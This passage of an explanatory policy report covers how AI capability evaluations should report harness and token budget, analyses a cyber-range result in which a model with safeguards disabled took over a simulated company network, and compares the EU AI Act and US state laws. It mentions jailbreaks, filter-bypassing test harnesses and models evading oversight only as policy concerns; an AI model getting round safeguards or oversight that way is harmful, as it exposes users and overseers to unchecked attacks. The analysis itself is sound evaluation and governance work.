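where b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A right answer to a hard question is evidence of greater ability than a right answer to an easy one. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-source models and found that one of them had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on the easier set. METR's time horizons follow a similar logic, with the time people need as the measure of difficulty.

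The third item covers the harness. Jo and Wilson apply it to their own experiment, where they allowed for differences in question phrasing but kept the sampling settings and the context the same. Their estimates therefore cannot show what would happen with a different system prompt. METR could complete the item by listing the harness it chose for each model as fixed and the six runs per task as averaged.

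*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* distinguishes three sources of an agent's performance more clearly than the other standards do: the model, the scaffold (harness) and the world, which includes the workspace and information available to the agent. Separating the world from the harness is useful when the same software runs in different surroundings. For example, if an agent fails to prove a theorem using Lean, a program that checks proofs, it may succeed with the same weights and harness after someone adds a helpful lemma to the files it can search. The paper's reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace.

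The record of a run, called a trace, can also support claims that a success rate cannot. Xuan and colleagues found that most of the interactive benchmarks they mapped score only whether the agent completed the task, and few score whether it recovers from mistakes. Two agents may both repair a program, one by finding the fault and the other with a fragile patch that happens to pass the tests. Keeping the traces lets others examine the difference later, even if the original testers only counted successes.

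### What published reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, write that companies' model reports often lack basic information about methods. Some reports give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Others change a published benchmark. For example, OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of a laboratory-protocol test with open-ended questions instead of the original multiple-choice ones. The new version may be a better test, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones, and readers need to know exactly what changed.

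STREAM can also be used as a rubric for grading reports. Its template is three pages long, so complying should take little effort compared with running the tests. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* includes an audit of public announcements that AI had solved open problems in mathematics, which found that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. These announcements may have different gaps from safety reports, so the audit doesn't establish how often safety reports leave out the harness.

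Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and a company may not want to reveal a private harness. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishing its statement with the report. That works only if the body is free to disagree with the report. METR's report on Sol required approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

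### Rewriting one headline

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The announcement's title, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, names the test, but a reader could easily turn it into a broader claim, such as "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network."

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its protections include single sign-on and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI didn't plant a route through the network. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research area's administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*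 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

The evidence supports four narrower statements:

- In AISI's test set-up, with its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run.
- It worked without human help, although a mistake in the router's configuration let it reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
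- The network was small and had no cloud identity services, no real users and no people or AI responding to intrusions. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.
- GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

The first statement should also include the token budget. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used about 73 million tokens or more. If AISI had capped them at 10 million, those runs would have ended before the agent reached the goal, unless it had used far fewer tokens. AISI might then have reported that the same weights usually fail. "Every completed run" also excludes any runs that didn't finish, and Starace's results on GAIA changed considerably depending on how he counted unfinished runs.

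*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* would class the router mistake as part of the world. We can't tell from the test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed without that mistake or only needed a few more steps.

The comparison with Sol is the best evidence about the weights. Astra's success rate was 100% and Sol's was zero. If AISI gave all three models the same harness and a similar budget, Astra's weights contributed something that Sol's could not in that set-up. Sol may still be capable of the attack. AISI notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve results.

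The broad headline also suggests that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out the attack, and that the attack would work on a company with a competent security team. AISI didn't test either claim. Checking the first would require a safeguard test, with a harness built to get past the filters, like the one AISI's experts made for GPT-5.5. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove the second, though he still called it a significant step up and urged organisations to reconsider their risks.

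A more accurate headline would be "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network that had no human defenders". This is nearly twice as long as the broad version but still short enough for a headline. The full report can describe the harness, the token budget and the router mistake.

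## The EU AI Act's duties on models and on systems

A test report can describe a model, its harness and its budget together, but a law must assign duties to specific companies. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives one set of duties to providers of general-purpose models and another to providers of AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Many companies build agents on models that someone else trained. Their duties under the Act depend mostly on the use they sell the agent for, and hardly at all on how capable it is.

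### How the Act defines models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. A general-purpose AI system uses such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. By these definitions, GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, and a tool that uses Astra only to sort invoices is an AI system but not a general-purpose one.

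None of the 68 entries defines "AI model" by itself. The nearest thing to a definition is in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. It describes models as essential components of AI systems, but models need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same imbalance across governance frameworks, where definitions of a model are sparse and often refer back to systems. According to the paper, this causes practical problems for laws like the AI Act, which give model providers and system providers different obligations.

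Under Recital 97, adding a plain chat window is enough to turn a model into a system. Adding a harness with tools, memory and self-checks that doubles the model's score also turns it into a system, and the Act has no separate term for the harness.

The rule is also hard to apply to models sold through an API. The European Commission counts API access as placing a model on the market, according to the questions and answers on its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. But OpenAI's API also offers retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings behind Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score, so an engineer would call the service a system. The Act's wording leaves unclear whether such features are "further components" in the sense of Recital 97.

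### Duties that follow the use and duties that follow the model

The Act's heaviest duties on systems, set out in Chapter III, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

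Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same weights in the same harness can therefore be high-risk when a company sells them for ranking job applicants and unregulated when it sells them for summarising meetings. The European Commission says on its AI Act service desk website that it expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements when it drafted the Act.

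Chapter V puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. Providers have extra duties if their model has "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is as capable as the most advanced models.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The system's intended purpose | The model's generality | The model's capabilities, or a decision by the Commission |
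| Who has them | The system's provider, with separate duties for deployers, importers and distributors | The model's provider | The model's provider |
| Main duties | Risk management, good data, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | The general-purpose duties, plus evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft |
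| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |

Some rules apply to systems that are not high-risk. The Act bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

The Act connects its duties on models and on systems by requiring a model's provider to give companies building on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Commission's list of what to include covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, the tools needed to integrate it and the data used to train and test it. The list does not include the harness or budget used for any test result, so a system builder could see Claude Opus 4.5's best score on CORE-Bench Hard without learning how much that score depended on Claude Code.

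The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage or certain other harms. To fill this gap, the Commission applies the same list of harms to models and adds serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. Because weights can't do anything without software around them, most incidents involving models will probably have to count as leading to harm indirectly.

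### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Article 51 of the Act gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, an unofficial copy of the law, is that the model has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. It also depends on the conditions under which the capabilities were recorded, which the definition does not specify. A developer comparing its model with Astra on ARC-AGI-3 could set the standard at 62.7% or at 99.9%, depending on the conditions.

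The Act avoids this difficulty in most cases by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). This figure doesn't depend on any harness, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Several American laws also use training compute to identify the most capable models. Once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. As a guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

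The harness matters again if a developer contests the presumption. The developer can submit evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and weak elicitation would help its case. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score would make the model look worse at learning unfamiliar games than its score in OpenAI's own harness would. The Commission can take uncertainty in the evidence into account. The developer's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, so it cannot postpone them by submitting a weak case and waiting for an answer.

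Adding safeguards doesn't change the classification either. The Commission holds that safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable, but that the model still presents the risk. To escape the classification, a developer has to show that the model would present no systemic risk even with its safeguards removed. This matches Harding and Sharadin's view that a content filter masks a model's ability without removing it.

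The Act treats safeguards differently in a ban that applies to systems from 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant for this, its provider breaks the rule only when such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Two companies could release the same weights in different systems, and only the one with poor safeguards would break the law. Judging the system with its safeguards is sensible for a ban on what the public can do with a product, but the systemic-risk rules also have to allow for someone stealing the weights or getting past the filters.

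### Tools as evidence about a model

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria. The first ones, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. These all describe the weights or how the developer made them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

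Weights have access to tools only through a harness, so this criterion for classifying a model partly describes a system. It could refer to the tools that the provider supplies in its own products, in which case a company could make its model look safer by releasing it without any. It could also refer to the tools that anyone might attach, in which case nearly every recent language model has access to nearly every tool, and models differ only in how well they use them. The Commission's service desk says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which fits the second reading a little better. Skill in using tools comes at least partly from the weights, and an evaluator can test it by giving several models the same tools.

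The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as the same model. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested would therefore be a single model in law if they came from one run, even though their results differed.

The Commission chose this rule because developers adjust their models constantly and it could not find a good boundary between minor and major changes. As a result, a release with a new name may not count legally as a new model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a later release from the same pre-training run may also have that extra time.

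### How the Code of Practice brings the harness back in

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, but leaves the details open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts, supplies many of them. Providers that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

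Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers should consider a model's affordances as well as its capabilities when they identify sources of systemic risk. Affordances are features of a model's situation that affect what it can do, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems. The Commission's service desk cites these provisions when it explains how the rules for models cover agents. If a provider following the Code expects customers to let its model run commands unsupervised, it therefore can't assess only how the model answers questions without tools.

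The Code's rules on elicitation go further, calling for state-of-the-art efforts to draw out what a model can do, for example by adjusting its harness, tools and computing budget or by fine-tuning it. At a minimum, evaluators should match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the way people are expected to use it, including an equivalent harness and tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, a test in Claude Code would come closer to this standard than a test in CORE-Agent, because Anthropic knew many customers would run the model in Claude Code.

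In effect, the model's provider has to test systems to meet a duty about its model. A rule for model providers probably can't do better, but the test can only include harnesses that the provider knows about or can build. The provider can't run every automated search for a better harness, like AgentFlow's, before release.

### An agent built on another company's model

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it in the EU through an API. A recruitment company in Lyon builds an agent on the model to read job applications, look up the applicants' published work and rank the applicants. The company writes the harness and sells the agent to employers under its own name.

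The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model with presumed systemic risk, so it has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Lyon company is the provider of an AI system, and the Act also calls it a downstream provider because it integrates a model into that system. The employers are deployers because they use the system in their work. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the Lyon company, not the developer, will need risk management, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment for the agent. If the developer sold its own hiring agent, it would have both sets of duties.

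The Lyon company will also need the developer's help, since it can't see the weights or the training data. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the system's provider needs. The EU's Omnibus adds fines for companies that don't make this agreement.

An employer can also become a provider without writing any software. Under activemind.legal's *Article 25*, another unofficial copy, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company also becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank applicants would therefore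 become a provider.

The agent's original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the employer access for testing. These obligations don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many providers of general-purpose agents will have a strong reason to include this prohibition in their terms.

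The agent's skill does not affect these roles. If the Lyon company rewrites its harness and the agent becomes twice as good at finding information about applicants, the company is still the provider of a high-risk hiring system, with the same duties. It will have to update its risk assessment, but it will not acquire the developer's duty to evaluate systemic risks.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

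Now suppose the Lyon company fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a recruitment company is likely to use.

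A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a substitute limit, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. These substitutes are usually much stricter, as three invented models illustrate.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit if the company knows this figure | Limit if it can't estimate it |
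|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| No systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

If a company doesn't know how much compute the developer used, its limit is lower by a factor of 3 for the first model, 30 for the second and 60 for the third. A company planning heavy fine-tuning therefore has good reason to ask the developer.

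If a company crosses the limit, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, though it may also take on systemic-risk duties. The Commission says few modifications currently reach this level and that the rule is mainly meant for the future.

Compute is a crude measure of how much a modification matters. A short fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals could make it much more dangerous while using far less than a third of the compute used to train it. It is unclear whether the Commission would treat the company responsible as a new provider. The Commission's service desk calls the one-third figure "indicative", which leaves room to look at the change itself. Its questions and answers on the guidelines are stricter and describe the figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court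 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Building a harness uses no training compute, as Riegler and colleagues point out, so it can never reach the limit. It also does not modify the model in the ordinary sense, because the weights stay the same and Recital 97 treats adding components as turning a model into a system. A company whose harness raised a model's score as much as the Provider Adapter raised Astra's would not become a model provider, but a company that spent enough compute on fine-tuning probably would, even if the score rose less.

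A harness can indirectly affect how much compute counts towards the limit if a company uses it to produce training data. Suppose the Lyon company runs its agent on thousands of applications, keeps the successful runs and fine-tunes the model on them. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, so the compute for the agent's runs would presumably count as well, although the harness itself would add nothing.

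### Whether the harness builder has a legal role

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls an AI system and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess its offensive capability. In their experiment, that was the team that built the pipeline around a small model. They say the Act has no clear role for such a team, because the team is not the model's provider and may not be a deployer either.

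The harness builder can be seen as the provider of an AI system, and the Commission's answer on agents supports this view. The Commission says that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it usually has some kind of interface. The rules for both models and systems then apply. The Commission calls its view of agents preliminary and says "typically" because the law doesn't define "AI agent".

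Riegler and colleagues anticipate this reply but think the Act's definition of a provider fits people who build harnesses only loosely, partly because a person becomes a provider only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and people often build harnesses for internal tests. But the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank in Frankfurt that builds and uses an agent to find flaws in its own software has probably put it into service.

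The objection is stronger when a research group builds a harness to measure a model, publishes the score and never uses the harness again. Even if running the test counted as putting the system into service, the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Outside evaluators whose results influence government decisions might therefore have no duties under the Act.

Riegler and colleagues also correctly note that the rule on substantial modification assumes a high-risk system that is already on the market, while many harness builders start from an open-weight model. But a builder who combines a model and a harness into a new product can become a provider without this rule, because the basic definition covers anyone who develops a system and sells it under their own name.

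Their last and most important reason is that the duties of companies integrating a model are fairly light, mostly concern information, and include no duty to assess offensive capability. For example, a company that sells an agent for finding and exploiting software flaws is the agent's provider, but Annex III doesn't obviously include security testing among its high-risk uses, and the agent isn't part of a medical device or another regulated product. If the agent isn't high-risk, the company has to avoid the banned practices, take steps to train its staff and perhaps tell users that they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't have to measure how well the agent can break into a network, or report the result to anyone. The model's developer has to assess cyber risks, but it may never have seen the agent's harness.

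So the Act has a role for most harness builders, but no duty for them that depends on capability. Giving them a new legal name would not fix this by itself, and neither would adding a use to Annex III, which the Commission reviews every year. A high-risk category for hacking tools would cover agents that companies sell for hacking, but not a general coding agent that is just as good at it.

Riegler and colleagues' complaint about a missing role does hold for people who publish a harness without a model, such as the developers of Goose and OpenCode. Without a model, such software might not "infer" how to generate outputs. If it doesn't, it isn't an AI system under the Act, and its publisher isn't a provider. The person who connects it to a model creates the system.

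Article 25 partly covers harness suppliers, because it requires written agreements with suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" as well as models. If the Lyon company bought its harness from a software firm, the two would need such an agreement. But the rule applies only to high-risk systems, and it exempts suppliers who publish components such as a harness under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

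Other EU laws apply to some harness builders. Riegler and colleagues cite the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes the manufacturer of a digital product responsible for the security of the whole product, including open-source parts made by others. The law therefore requires a company to protect its agent from attack, but it doesn't cover attacks that the agent could carry out.

The duty Riegler and colleagues propose would apply to evaluators, integrators and buyers who report capability figures or rely on them. They don't propose a new form of liability, and they accept that attackers would ignore the duty. The proposal is modest, and the Code of Practice already includes something similar for one group, the providers of systemic-risk models.

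### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information from a provider, request access to a model to evaluate it, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, puts the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

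An official evaluation will need a harness, as any other evaluation does. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day for Annex III uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For sixteen months, the Commission can fine the American developer for failing to evaluate its model properly, but no authority can penalise the Lyon company for selling a hiring agent without the required human oversight.

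The Lyon company could avoid the high-risk duties entirely, rather than just delay them. The duties apply to a system already on the market on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the company starts selling its agent in 2026, it will have to decide whether each later update counts as a significant change. Replacing the model seems an obvious candidate, but HAL's tests found that a new harness can change an agent's results just as much. The Omnibus refers to the system's design as a whole, so it gives no reason to treat the two kinds of change differently.

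The Omnibus also changed who supervises systems. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks. Separately, the AI Office supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

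Under this rule, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's Codex when it runs an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Code when it runs Claude. If an independent company sells a coding agent that runs Claude, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises only the model. Two products with the same weights and nearly the same abilities can have different supervisors because different companies wrote their harnesses.

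For products from the large developers, the arrangement has the practical advantage that one office can examine the weights, the harness and the safeguards together. The office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain how it works, inspect premises in the EU, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't cooperate.

If the Lyon company's agent ranks applicants unfairly, the evidence is split between two authorities. The national authority can examine the prompts, the search tool and the logs, while the AI Office has the power to examine the model. Neither can tell from its own evidence alone whether the fault came from the weights, the harness or the way they interact. Swapping first the model and then the harness would help locate the fault, but that requires the two authorities or the two companies to cooperate.

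## Laws that define duties by training compute

In the EU, training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, which the developer can contest. California, New York and Illinois instead include a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, in the definition of the models their laws cover. A model trained with less compute is not covered, however capable it is, and a developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is weak.

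California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a template common to all three laws.

### Which models and developers the state laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The law therefore applies the compute threshold to the model but places the duties on its developer. The New York State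 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, use nearly the same words.

All three laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

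The count is less clear when two companies each do part of the training. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 1 × 10²⁵ of its own. The combined total passes the threshold, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The Illinois bill leaves out that phrase, so the start-up is more likely to count as a frontier developer there.

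SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs from its input. This is close to the EU's definition of an AI system, and read literally, it would make Codex running GPT-6 Astra a model. The rest of the law suggests a narrower meaning. Deploying a frontier model includes making it available for "combination with other software", which would be odd if the model already included that software. A different Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, avoids this ambiguity by calling a model a "component of a system".

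Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original version instead covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute. It also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue. The amended definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation, so a small model that has learned many of a larger one's skills counts only if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

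A model can have dangerous capabilities long before its developer earns revenue from it. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a frontier model without meeting a revenue-based definition of a large developer.

### What developers must assess

A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to test what the model can do.

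The laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. In the framework, the developer must explain how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them and responds. It must also summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

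The framework must also cover the risks of the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These rules matter for agents because a company's staff may run an unreleased model in harnesses that no customer has.

The three laws differ more in how they check on developers than in whom they cover.

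| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement that a large developer must file before operating in the state | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Illinois auditors will have access to unredacted documents and will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. They might find that it skipped a promised test, but the bill doesn't ask them to judge whether the promised tests were good enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

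### South Korea's threshold for systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* says the draft decree applied the threshold to an "AI system" whose cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations. The system must also meet criteria that the science minister sets in light of technical progress and the degree of risk. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also refers to AI systems and says their operators may need a risk management plan and user protections throughout the system's life cycle.

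Lawyers don't use "model" and "system" consistently. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says that an AI *model* is covered if the compute used to train the *system* reaches the threshold and the system is state of the art, among other conditions.

Whether a law refers to a "model" or a "system" barely changes the compute count for a system with one model, because a harness normally involves no training. It could matter for a system with several models. If a company combines four models that each took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, none is a frontier model under California law, but the "cumulative" computation behind the whole system is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

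The choice also affects who has duties, since many companies can build systems around one model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticised the Act's definition of an AI system as too broad and its regulatory triggers as blunt. The frontier rules may have had little effect at first. A news summary reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* says Korea believed no current model met the threshold.

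### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers use training compute because it has been a rough guide to capability and developers can estimate it in advance. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling laws, which relate training resources to a model's performance, let regulators roughly predict how large an advance a new model will be. Regulators can also see which companies are buying these resources and concentrate on the few that can afford the largest training runs.

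From 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The agency must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A benchmark score would meet all three criteria poorly, because nobody knows it before training and it depends on the harness and budget used in testing.

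*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for them, although the public relies on developers to do so.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is somewhat arbitrary. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research had identified it as the point where models become dangerous, and that the bill's supporters meant it to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will cover more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test will exempt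 some of their developers from the heavier duties.

### What the count leaves out

Training compute became a worse guide to capability when developers found that models do better if they reason for longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason this way, and its performance improved with the compute it used at run time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though its training probably used well under 10²⁶ operations.

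The state laws partly address this objection because they count compute used for reinforcement learning. But if a round that uses little compute greatly improves a model, the total barely increases. The laws also don't count compute used at run time, although larger token budgets improved results on AISI's cyber ranges.

Adding run-time compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem. By a common rule of thumb, generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. A single well-funded attack that generated 100 million tokens, with a model using 100 billion parameters at a time, would add about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one five-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. If the law instead added up every customer's use, a weak but popular chatbot might pass the threshold.

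The state laws also don't account for how many models work together. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train stays below the threshold even if a harness makes a hundred copies of it far more capable as a team. A better harness doesn't add to the training compute counted either, however much it raises a model's scores.

Even the training total is open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if they are allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. The state definitions don't mention either, and they don't say whether to count the compute used to generate training data. Two states with identical wording could settle these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in only one of them.

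The Center for Data Innovation would rather have a federal body develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and updated over time. Such a definition would cover small but capable models, but the federal body would still have to choose a harness and a budget for measuring the capabilities.

### One new harness under four laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes all the required reports. In the developer's harness, the model takes over a simulated hospital network in 20% of attempts. A start-up then buys API access to the model and builds a harness that raises the rate to 40%. None of the four laws creates a duty simply because the rate has doubled.

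The start-up has no duties under these laws in the three American states because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE, even if they access the models through an API. The definitions in California and Illinois also exclude such companies.

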